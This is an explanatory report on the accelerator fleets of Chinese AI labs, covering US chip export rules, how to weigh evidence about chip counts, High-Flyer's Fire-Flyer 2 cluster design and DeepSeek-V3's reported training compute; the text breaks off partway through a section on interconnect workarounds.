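# The computing power behind DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and other leading Chinese AI labs

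## What is being counted, and what kinds of evidence are there?

Companies train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together on one calculation for weeks or months. How many of these chips China's leading AI developers have, who owns them and where they are has been in dispute since the winter of 2024–25. That winter DeepSeek, then little known outside the field, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and reported training it on 2,048 chips. An American executive soon said he believed the company held about 50,000. Similar disputes have since arisen over other Chinese developers. They matter to governments because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful chips to China since 2022, and because the Chinese government intends to pool data-centre capacity across the country through a state-coordinated computing network. The main question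 is whether China's best models depend on that network or on a handful of private clusters.

Eight companies come up repeatedly. DeepSeek belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM series. MiniMax, like Zhipu, is publicly traded. The other four are large platform companies with in-house AI labs. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, develops Qwen. ByteDance owns TikTok, and Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat. Meituan, best known for food delivery, releases the LongCat models.

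The chips are accelerators, processors built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. Nvidia calls its accelerators GPUs, and Huawei calls its Ascend accelerators NPUs.

### Run, cluster, fleet and access

A phrase like "DeepSeek's GPUs" can mean four different things. It can mean the accelerators used in one final training run, or a cluster, which is a set of accelerators networked closely enough that all of them could work on one run. It can also mean the fleet, which is all the accelerators a company owns or can use across all its sites and purposes, or access, which is the right to use accelerators that someone else owns, usually by renting them. Rented chips are part of the renter's fleet and also appear on the owner's books, so two companies can both truthfully count the same chip.

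It is easy to confuse the number of GPUs used for one training run with the number in a cluster or a company's whole fleet. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) compared the 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used for one run with the 49,152 in two Meta clusters and the 1.3 million Meta planned to have in its whole fleet by the end of 2025. The gap between DeepSeek and Meta was real, but these figures don't show how large it was.

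DeepSeek's figure for training one model can be accurate even if the company has many times more computing power than that run used. Its researchers counted just under 2.8 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour) for the final training of DeepSeek-V3, and multiplied them by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get a cost of about $5.6 million. As heise online's *DeepSeek* points out, they also warned that this sum left out their earlier research and their ablation experiments, in which a lab removes or changes one part of a design to see what it contributes. Those experiments also need accelerators, as do inference (running finished models for users) and work on the next model, and all of this can happen at the same time on other machines. DeepSeek's co-founder Liang Wenfeng had said that the company owned a cluster of 10,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, according to Sherwood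 News. By the company's own account, then, its fleet was several times the size of the one used for the V3 run, even without counting higher outside estimates.

A large fleet also doesn't imply a large training run. Chips in different cities cannot easily train one model together, and a company with a popular service can use most of its accelerators to answer users. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* cites a CNBC report that Moonshot was negotiating to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs in Europe, chiefly for inference, though it also asked about training capacity. Such a lease would add at least 8,000 GPUs to Moonshot's fleet, but it would not show how many chips trained a Kimi model.

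### The chips, and how to convert between them

An accelerator's computing speed, memory and link speed determine what it is good for. Computing speed is how fast it does arithmetic. Memory size limits how much of a model fits on one chip, and memory speed limits how quickly the chip can read the model. Link speed is how fast chips exchange partial results, which they must do constantly when one model spans thousands of them.

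The speeds, memory sizes and link rates in the table are the manufacturers' published figures, rounded. The number in brackets is each chip's computing speed as a multiple of the H100's. The legal status is as of early December 2026.

| Chip | Computing speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Memory | Link speed | Legal status for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 312 (0.3) | 80 GB, 2 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Barred since October 2022 |
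| Nvidia H100 | 1,000 (1) | 80 GB, 3.4 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Barred since October 2022 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1,000 (1) | 80 GB, 3.4 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Made for China; barred since the rule of October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 150 (0.15) | 96 GB, 4 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Made for China; US permits sales to vetted firms; Chinese government halted purchases in 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,000 (1) | 141 GB, 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | US licences case by case since January 2026; Chinese government restricts imports |
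| Nvidia B300 | about 2,500 (2.5) | 288 GB, 8 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s | Barred |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 800 (0.8) | 128 GB, 3.2 TB/s | 784 GB/s | Chinese product; no import needed |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 500 (0.5) | 144 GB, 4 TB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Chinese product; Huawei planned its launch for late 2026 |

Huawei quotes the 950DT at 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. The table halves this figure because chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 all belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, so a count of "Hopper GPUs" can mix chips whose speeds differ by a factor of more than six. The B300 belongs to the next generation, Blackwell.

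The H800 computes as fast as an H100, but Nvidia roughly halved the rate at which the chips exchange data to comply with the 2022 American export limits. A lab that trains on H800s loses time whenever chips wait for one another. It can recover much of that time with software that sends less data or sends it while the chips are doing other work.

For the H20, Nvidia instead kept the links at full speed and cut the arithmetic speed to less than a sixth of an H100's, while fitting more and faster memory than the H100 has. This makes the H20 a poor chip for pre-training, the main training run on large text data, but quite a good one for inference. When answering a user, a model must read its parameters from memory for every piece of text it produces, so memory often limits it before arithmetic does.

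The size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Converting GPU-hours to FLOP requires the speed of the chip. The American rules measure speed in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. That gives each H100 16,000 TPP, or 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek's V3 run used 2.78 million GPU-hours on H800s, which is about 57 days on 2,048 chips. H800s have the same speed by this measure, and 2.78 million hours is about 10^10 seconds, so the run took at most 10^25 FLOP. No real run keeps its chips at full speed; at 35% of peak, a common working assumption, the total is about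 3.5 × 10^24.

H100-equivalents express a mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. Ten thousand A100s equal about 3,000 H100-equivalents, and ten thousand H20s about 1,500. The unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, so it understates the capacity of a fleet of H20s used mostly for inference.

### The rules since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, first restricted advanced chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800. A year later BIS tightened the limits to catch chips designed to fall just below them, and extended the restrictions to companies abroad that are headquartered in China, as Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules* recounts. That ended legal sales of the H800, so any that a Chinese lab bought lawfully date from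 a short window, mostly in 2023.

The H20 came next, until the Trump administration stopped its export too in April 2025. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that the administration then reversed this decision, but that the Chinese government effectively halted purchases around August. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero.

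In December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200 chip. A BIS rule implementing this took effect on 15 January 2026, and officials now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive, and a third party must test the chips in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

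In the same week, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter the country, and officials told technology companies to buy it only where necessary. TradingPedia's sources could not say whether this was meant to last. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn't sold a single H200 to China* reports that nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told Congress that, to his knowledge, his department had not yet approved any sales. Licences followed in the spring. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but that most of each company's allowance, apparently up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

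By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, whereas AsiaOne describes technology firms that want the chips and a government that will not let them in.

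Blackwell chips never got an opening of this kind. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued a memo clarifying that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the receiving office is, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026). The doubt was about subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, which might have bought Blackwell chips without a licence. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to a BIS spokesperson, the requirement had been in place since 2023, so the memo restated an existing rule. Data centres that had already received such chips could keep using them until further notice.

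The law on renting chips abroad stayed unclear for three years. The 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not mention cases where the chips stay in Malaysia and only the computing goes to China. BIS had earlier advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chinese companies rented on that understanding, and data centres in Southeast Asia grew to serve them.

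BIS closed this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide covered chips for a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to 750 H100s by the conversion above. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. BIS also says the 2023 rule already covered rented computing, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) openly mocks. The legality of Chinese labs' earlier rentals is therefore disputed.

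### What each kind of evidence can prove

A lab's own technical paper is usually the best source on a single training run. Only the developer knows how many chips the run used and for how long, and outsiders can check whether the stated GPU-hours fit the stated size of the model. But labs can leave out important details. As heise online notes, DeepSeek's paper on R1, the reasoning model that followed V3, did not say what hardware was used. A lab that used barred chips has a strong reason to omit the same information.

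Since November 2026, it has been possible to check part of what a lab reports without its cooperation. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* uses a model's finished weights to infer which type of GPU generated their starting values. Weights, the numbers that training adjusts, begin as pseudo-random values, and traces of these survive training. A GPU generates the values in parallel, dividing the work according to how many processor cores it has: 132 on Hopper chips, 148 on the B200 and B300, and 152 on the GB200 and GB300 (also Blackwell). The researchers searched some 6 trillion combinations of random seed and core layout for the one that reproduces the traces. Chance alone should yield a best match of about 8 standard deviations; the strongest matches for six recent Chinese models lie between 49 and 1,385. The method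 also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware.

That is strong evidence about the chip on which a model was started, and anyone with the published weights can repeat the search. It is only indirect evidence about the chips used for training. It does not show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke a law, and the method works only on models whose weights are public. It also cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or an H200, because they share a layout. For V3, the legally important claim that the chips were H800s therefore still depends on DeepSeek's own statement.

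Filings are the strongest evidence of ownership. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose its spending on computing and is liable if it misleads investors, though it usually reports the amount spent and not the number of chips. Credit filings can be more specific, because a lender wants to know exactly which machines secure a loan. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues at the New York Times used corporate filings, many of them registered with China's central bank, to trace nearly 400 Nvidia servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips. At the usual eight GPUs per server, the servers hold roughly 3,200 chips in total, more than DeepSeek reported using for V3. But the company that holds a server may not be the one using it.

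The next kind of evidence is statements by named officials. They may have seen intelligence or licensing data that nobody else has, and they stake their reputation on what they say. But they also have policies to defend and seldom publish their evidence. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used other GB300s in Thailand, "likely" to train its models, as quoted by Stan (2026), in *White House*. He was claiming that Moonshot owned some chips and had access to others, and guessing at what it used them for.

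Official data also need care, because they can count approved shipments rather than chips delivered. A congressional committee disclosed that US officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Several big internet companies had actually received about 10,000 H200s each by November, Financial Express reports, citing Reuters.

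Press reports from unnamed sources rank lower because readers cannot examine the source, and because ten outlets repeating one agency's story still amount to one report. They are more reliable on events that many people witness, such as an order to customs agents, than on totals. For example, at TradingPedia's price of about $27,000 each, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, yet Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Both figures can be right if Nvidia booked most of the chips in other quarters or has not booked them yet. Until someone explains the gap, the sales Nvidia reported to investors deserve more trust than the anonymous count of the stockpile.

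Analysts' models come last, although they supply most of the totals in circulation. Analysts calculate these totals from a few known quantities and assumptions about the rest. Unemployment Labs estimated the size of recent runs by multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens and by six, then dividing by the computation one chip can do in two to three months at 35% of its peak speed. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, this gives a best estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell GPUs and a possible range of 1,000 to 8,000. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported. Estimates of whole fleets can't be checked this way. The consultancy SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 GPUs by adding up purchases, some of them on the grey market, that no DeepSeek paper or filing confirms.

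## What did High-Flyer build with its Fire-Flyer systems?

DeepSeek's oldest large cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, is better documented because the engineers who built it have published its design, power use and failure logs. Its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, trades Chinese shares by computer and was buying GPUs long before it founded DeepSeek in 2023. According to the company history on High-Flyer's website, a deep-learning model first picked shares for live trading on 21 October 2016. By the end of 2017 the fund used AI models in almost all its strategies, and soon single machines could no longer train them fast enough.

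### From one GPU to 10,000

High-Flyer's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told Yu (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer* that the fund went from one GPU to 100 in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000. Commercial data centres hosted the first few hundred but couldn't handle more, so High-Flyer built its own server room. Liang said that trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs. He attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do, and said OpenAI's GPT-3 had made it clear in 2020 that progress would take a lot of computing power.

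Fire-Flyer 1 started with 500 GPUs and had 1,100 when it went into service in 2020. High-Flyer retired it after 18 months. High-Flyer puts the total investment at about 200 million yuan (roughly $28 million), not all of it for machines. In June 2020, the fund's chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, said it had invested nearly 200 million yuan in hardware and software over three years, including a little over 100 million for hardware. He also said the fund reinvested about 70% of its yearly revenue in research and development, according to the translation in Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*.

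It is unclear which GPUs Fire-Flyer 1 used, and High-Flyer doesn't name the model. Baptista (2025), in the Reuters report *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China's DeepSeek*, describes them as A100s. They can't all have been A100s, because High-Flyer lists the first 500 alongside the founding of its AI subsidiary, which Yu dates to 2019, and Nvidia launched the A100 in May 2020. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, reports that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, which fits Fire-Flyer 2.

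High-Flyer spent a billion yuan (about $138 million) on Fire-Flyer 2, or about 100,000 yuan for each of its roughly 10,000 A100s, including servers and network. Baptista and Yu both report that Fire-Flyer 2 had all of these GPUs in 2021, but High-Flyer's own history suggests that the cluster grew in two stages. The entry after the one on construction, evidently for 2022, describes an expansion that joined several 800-port networks and doubled the computing capacity. High-Flyer does not state whether the billion yuan covered this expansion.

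The usage figures for that year also suggest that the cluster was built in two stages. High-Flyer reports 56.74 million GPU-hours at an average occupancy of at least 96%. At 96% occupancy, 10,000 GPUs would have delivered about 84 million GPU-hours. The reported total implies an average of about 6,700 GPUs, which is consistent with the cluster having only half its GPUs for most of the year.

Most of the work was small. The cluster ran 1.35 million tasks, which averaged 42 GPU-hours each, or about five hours on one eight-GPU server. High-Flyer gave 27% of the hours, which its own staff would have left idle, to "research support". Outside researchers could apply for an account and connect to the cluster over a private network link, according to a High-Flyer user guide. High-Flyer's *Empowered, Inspired and Enabled by AI* reports 96% use of the cluster and 85% use of the GPUs for February 2022.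 These figures measure how busy the machines were, and a GPU that is busy 85% of the time can still run far below its peak speed.

### Cheaper GPUs and a smaller network

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by DeepSeek staff including Liang, describes the design. The main decision was not to use Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100. It holds eight A100s on a special board, where NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs, joins all eight at 600 GB/s. Nvidia also sold the A100 as a card for a PCIe slot, the standard socket in ordinary servers. The card has a lower power limit, so it is slower under full load, and NVLink does not connect it to all the other GPUs in the server.

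High-Flyer put eight of these cards in each server, or node, with two AMD processors and one 200-gigabit-per-second network adapter. A DGX-A100 has nine such adapters. Each card had 40 GB of memory, half as much as the later version of the A100. This was enough in 2021, because most of the models High-Flyer expected to train had fewer than a billion parameters, and one adapter could carry both their training data and the traffic between nodes. The engineers had left room for NVLink bridges, small connectors that join two neighbouring cards at 600 GB/s, and fitted them when they began training large language models, which need more memory and bandwidth.

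High-Flyer's engineers also saved money on the network. It uses InfiniBand, a fast technology common in supercomputers, and switches with 40 ports each. In a two-layer "fat tree", 40 lower switches each connect to 20 machines and 20 upper switches. Every machine then has a full-speed path to every other, but the network can't grow past 800 machines. High-Flyer had about 1,250 GPU nodes and nearly 200 storage servers. Instead of adding a third layer of switches to connect them all, the engineers built two separate 800-port zones, each with about 600 GPU nodes, and ran a few links between them. Every storage server has an adapter in each zone, so both halves of the cluster read the same files. The scheduling software lets only one job at a time run across both zones.

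Storage traffic and traffic between GPUs share the same cables, which saves switches, but a burst of file reads can hold up a training run. To prevent this, An and colleagues gave each kind of traffic its own lane within the cables and spread the storage servers evenly over the switches. They turned off the standard congestion control because they found no setting that suited both.

They compared the result with a DGX-A100 cluster of the same size. The costs are in relative units, not in a currency.

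| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured speed per GPU (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 220 | 263 | 84% |
| Power per node (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 | 60% |
| Switches for 10,000 GPUs | 122 | 1,320 | 9% |
| Cost of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 | 59% |
| Cost of network | 350 | 4,000 | 9% |
| Total cost | 11,600 | 23,000 | 50% |

This is the basis for the paper's main claim, that Fire-Flyer 2 performs close to the DGX-A100 at half the cost and with 40% less energy. The savings per operation are smaller because each GPU is slower. Dividing cost and energy use by speed, we find that Fire-Flyer 2 costs about 60% as much per operation as the DGX design and uses about 72% as much energy.

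The speeds come from matrix multiplication on single GPUs, which does not use the network. An and colleagues did not train the same model on both kinds of cluster, so they have not shown how much of the 84% remains when thousands of GPUs have to exchange data. The DGX design should do better in that situation because it has extra links and adapters.

At 2,500 watts each, 1,250 nodes draw about 3.1 megawatts, and the paper gives just over 3 megawatts for the whole system. That is about 27 million kilowatt-hours a year. At a plausible industrial price of half a yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about 13 million yuan a year, or 1.3% of the billion-yuan investment. Liang told Yu that electricity and maintenance together came to about 1% of the hardware cost a year, which is close but a little low.

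### How HFReduce adds up the gradients

Cheap nodes with a single adapter are only useful for large training runs if the software wastes little time on communication. The most common kind of communication comes from data parallelism, in which every GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different examples. Each GPU computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust every parameter. Before the copies can be updated, all GPUs need the sum of all the gradients. Engineers call this operation allreduce, and Nvidia supplies a software library for it called NCCL. High-Flyer wrote its own, HFReduce, which does most of the work on the ordinary processors:

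1. Each of the eight GPUs in a node copies its gradients to the node's main memory, one chunk at a time, while it carries on computing.
2. As soon as all eight copies of a chunk have arrived, the processor adds them up.
3. The nodes then combine their sums over the network, which the software arranges as a tree. Each node receives partial sums from the nodes below it, adds its own and passes the result up. The node at the top ends up with the total and sends it back down. HFReduce runs two such trees at once to make full use of every node's connection.
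4. Each processor writes the total back to its eight GPUs, which update their copies of the model.

The chunks overlap, so the network is already adding up the first ones while the GPUs are still copying later ones.

NCCL passes data around a ring of GPUs. In a ring of n GPUs, each unit of data creates (2n − 1)/n units of traffic, or close to two, in each direction on every GPU's PCIe connection. HFReduce creates only one, because each GPU copies the data out once and back once. It also doesn't use the GPU's computing cores, which NCCL uses for the addition.

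In tests with 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved data between nodes at 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s for NCCL. NCCL was slower partly because these machines' AMD processors lacked a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and the network adapter.

Main memory bandwidth limits HFReduce's speed. Each byte of gradient requires 24 bytes of memory reads and writes, and practical bandwidth is about 320 GB/s, so the ceiling is about 13 GB/s. The engineers expected to reach 12 GB/s but got just over 8 GB/s. They traced the gap to two of the eight GPUs, which share one connection to the processor. Once the NVLink bridges were in place, each pair of GPUs could add its gradients before sending them to memory, and the speed rose above 10 GB/s.

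### HaiScale, 3FS and the HAI Platform

HaiScale is High-Flyer's set of tools for splitting a training job across many GPUs. *haiscale* (小杞, 2022), a December 2022 post on the company's blog, lists four of them, including tools for models too big for one GPU, so High-Flyer was working on such tools several months before it announced DeepSeek. One tool uses HFReduce for ordinary data parallelism. In tests by An and colleagues, it halved the training time of an image model compared with the standard PyTorch software.

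Another part of HaiScale splits a model's layers between GPUs, which pass intermediate results along a pipeline. The eight GPUs in a Fire-Flyer 2 node would otherwise all need its single network adapter at the same moment, so HaiScale assigns each one to a different copy of the pipeline, which makes them send at different times.

An and colleagues measured how well this scales by training the same model on more and more GPUs. For LLaMA-13B, a language model from Meta, they report 91% parallel efficiency, meaning 91% of the speed-up that perfect scaling would give. Their own timings give only 82%, because a training step took 64.1 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.7 seconds on 512, a 6.6-fold speed-up from eight times the hardware. They also tested DeepSeekMoE-16B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each piece of text passes through only some parts of the model, and those parts can sit on different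 GPUs. Its reported efficiency does match the timings. Relative to 40 GPUs, it was 93% on 320 GPUs but fell to 76% on 640, the largest number they tried.

3FS, the file system, spreads files over 2,880 solid-state drives in 180 storage servers and keeps two copies of everything, which leaves more than 20 petabytes of usable space. It can read 8 terabytes a second in total. Its main use for language models is saving checkpoints, copies of a partly trained model that let a run restart after a fault. It saves one about every five minutes, in a few seconds and without pausing the training, so a crash erases at most about five minutes of work.

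Crashes were routine, and the engineers counted 292 memory errors, network dropouts and GPU faults in the six months from October 2023. The NVLink bridges were the least reliable part, with 5,521 errors in a year.

The HAI Platform schedules jobs across the cluster by time-sharing. When a more urgent job arrives, the platform signals a running one to save a checkpoint and stop, then resumes it later. High-Flyer requires users to write code that can resume this way. An and colleagues credit the platform with 99% utilisation, compared with 96% in High-Flyer's earlier figures. This scheduling suits a company with many small experiments and an occasional large run, because the small jobs fill whatever capacity the large one leaves free.

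### How large a model could it have trained?

At their specified peak of 312 trillion operations a second, 10,000 A100s would perform 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. At 35% of peak, the share assumed earlier for DeepSeek-V3, they would perform 8.5 × 10^24, about two and a half times the total for V3's training run. One zone with 4,800 GPUs could perform about 4 × 10^24 in the same time at the same share of peak, slightly more than V3 took.

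These totals are upper limits for a real model. The largest training test in the paper used 640 GPUs, and nobody has published a run across a whole zone. The PCIe cards also reached only 220 trillion operations a second in plain matrix multiplication, so reaching 35% of the specified peak would require sustaining half of that speed through a full training run. Fire-Flyer 2 was large enough for V3 on paper, but its network was a poor fit. V3 is a mixture of experts, and such models make every GPU exchange data with many others at once, which is difficult when eight GPUs share one adapter. An and colleagues therefore planned to give each GPU its own adapter in their next design. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s.

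### What remains unknown, and why the cluster matters

The location of Fire-Flyer 2 is not public. The paper lists a Beijing address for its authors, and High-Flyer's AI subsidiary is in Hangzhou, but the servers could be elsewhere.

It is also unclear whether the machines still run. The failure logs end on 31 March 2024, and An and colleagues thank the team for a cluster that "now supports" the training of DeepSeek's models, so it was in use that year. Most of its GPUs would be about five years old by now. High-Flyer retired Fire-Flyer 1 after 18 months, and Liang told Yu that the company had sold old GPUs second-hand at good prices, so it may have replaced these too. An and colleagues don't list any later purchases. They sketch a successor whose network could connect up to 32,768 GPUs, but that figure is the capacity of a design and doesn't show how many GPUs High-Flyer owned.

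High-Flyer probably bought the GPUs legally, though no invoices are public. Baptista dates the American ban on A100 exports to September 2022, a month before the general rule, and writes that High-Flyer's clusters were running long before the controls. That is true of the half that High-Flyer built in 2021, but less clear for the second half. If the cluster doubled in a single step, the GPU-hours for 2022 would put that step in about August. GPUs running in August must have arrived before the ban, so even this late date is compatible with a lawful purchase.

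The cluster's funding was private, as far as anyone has shown. High-Flyer managed about 100 billion yuan at its peak and paid for research out of its revenue, and Liang holds 99% of the voting rights, according to Chinese corporate records that Baptista cites. Neither High-Flyer nor the journalists who have examined its records mention state funding for the cluster, although smaller benefits, such as cheap electricity or tax relief, might not appear in those records.

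In May 2023 Yu cited a report by the Chinese magazine Caijing that at most five companies in China had more than 10,000 GPUs, and High-Flyer was one of them. DeepSeek, which High-Flyer announced that month, could therefore start with a large cluster without a government allocation. Export controls could not take those GPUs away but limited what it could add. In July 2024 Liang told Waves, the outlet that had published Yu's interview, that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

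## What compute did DeepSeek report for V3 and R1?

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the fastest chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China for most of 2023. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) reports that number, along with the GPU-hours and an estimated cost. DeepSeek released the reasoning model R1 a month later but gave no comparable figures for it until September 2025.

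### The V3 figures

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek reports the GPU-hours and cost for three stages of training. Dividing the GPU-hours by 2,048 GPUs gives the length of each stage.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Days on 2,048 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54.2 |
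| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 56.7 |

DeepSeek calls the machines "our cluster", so it probably paid no rent. The $5.576 million is an estimate of what renting them for the same hours would have cost. DeepSeek also wrote that the sum covers "only the official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data".

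The GPU-hours look like the result of a calculation too. DeepSeek's engineers report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day when training V3. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54.3 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is within 0.1% of the reported total for pre-training. The daily figure appears to be calculated from the duration of one training step, 19.9 seconds, assuming the GPUs ran 24 hours a day without a pause. If so, the published total leaves out any time the GPUs stood idle after a fault. DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier version of the model and repeat part of the run. That doesn't rule out hardware faults, which appear in the failure logs from Fire-Flyer 2, but with frequent checkpoints they would probably have added days rather than months to the run.

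### Do the hours fit the model?

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model processes the token, and about four more when the software works out how to adjust the parameters. For V3 that gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Pre-training used 2.664 million GPU-hours, or 9.6 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. Each H800 therefore averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 34% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

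DeepSeek's own count, from Zhao and colleagues, is a little higher, at about 250 billion operations per token, because it includes the attention calculations, which relate each token to the ones before it and which the simple formula mostly leaves out. On that basis, the run took 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and each GPU sustained 3.85 × 10^14 operations a second, or 39% of peak. The paper also gives 44%, but that figure includes the half of the attention calculations that relate tokens to later ones, which the model doesn't use.

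These rates are plausible, though on the high side for chips with slow links. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), which collects published training figures from developers, lists about 6 million GPU-hours and 15 trillion tokens for Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model. The same formula gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations a second for each of its 4,096 H200s, which have the same peak speed as V3's GPUs. V3's rate is 17% higher. Part of the difference may come from idle time that DeepSeek did not count, and part from V3's use of faster 8-bit numbers for most of its arithmetic. V3's GPUs ran at less than a fifth of their peak 8-bit speed.

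*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to V3 and arrives at similar totals of 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU-hours. This only tests whether DeepSeek's figures are consistent, because the formulas start from the model size that DeepSeek published and assume a typical speed for each GPU.

V3's total looks small mainly because of the model's design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million, about 11 times as many, that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or weaker results. Unlike V3, Llama uses all its 405 billion parameters for every token, which by Zhao and colleagues' count takes 2,448 billion operations, almost ten times as many as V3. If the two models were trained on about the same amount of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design explains nearly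 the whole gap, and DeepSeek would not have needed unusually fast chips or undisclosed extra ones.

DeepSeek's token count and chip type remain unverified. Anyone can count the parameters in the published weights, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it used, and twice as many tokens would have meant twice the FLOP. The FLOP calculation also doesn't show whether the chips were H800s or H100s.

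### How DeepSeek worked around the slow links

The H800's reduced NVLink speed of 400 GB/s is 200 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek fitted every server with eight 400-gigabit network adapters, one per GPU, partly to make up for this. Each GPU had 16 times as much bandwidth to other servers as a GPU on Fire-Flyer 2, but it could still send data to other GPUs in the same server about four times as fast as to the rest of the cluster.

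The mixture-of-experts design saved the most arithmetic but also put the heaviest load on these links. In most of V3's layers, a token goes to one shared expert, which handles every token, and to 8 of 256 others. During training, the 256 experts were spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers, with four experts on each GPU. In each of these layers, tokens had to travel to the GPUs that held their experts and the results had to travel back. DeepSeek estimated that without countermeasures this communication would take about as long as the computing.

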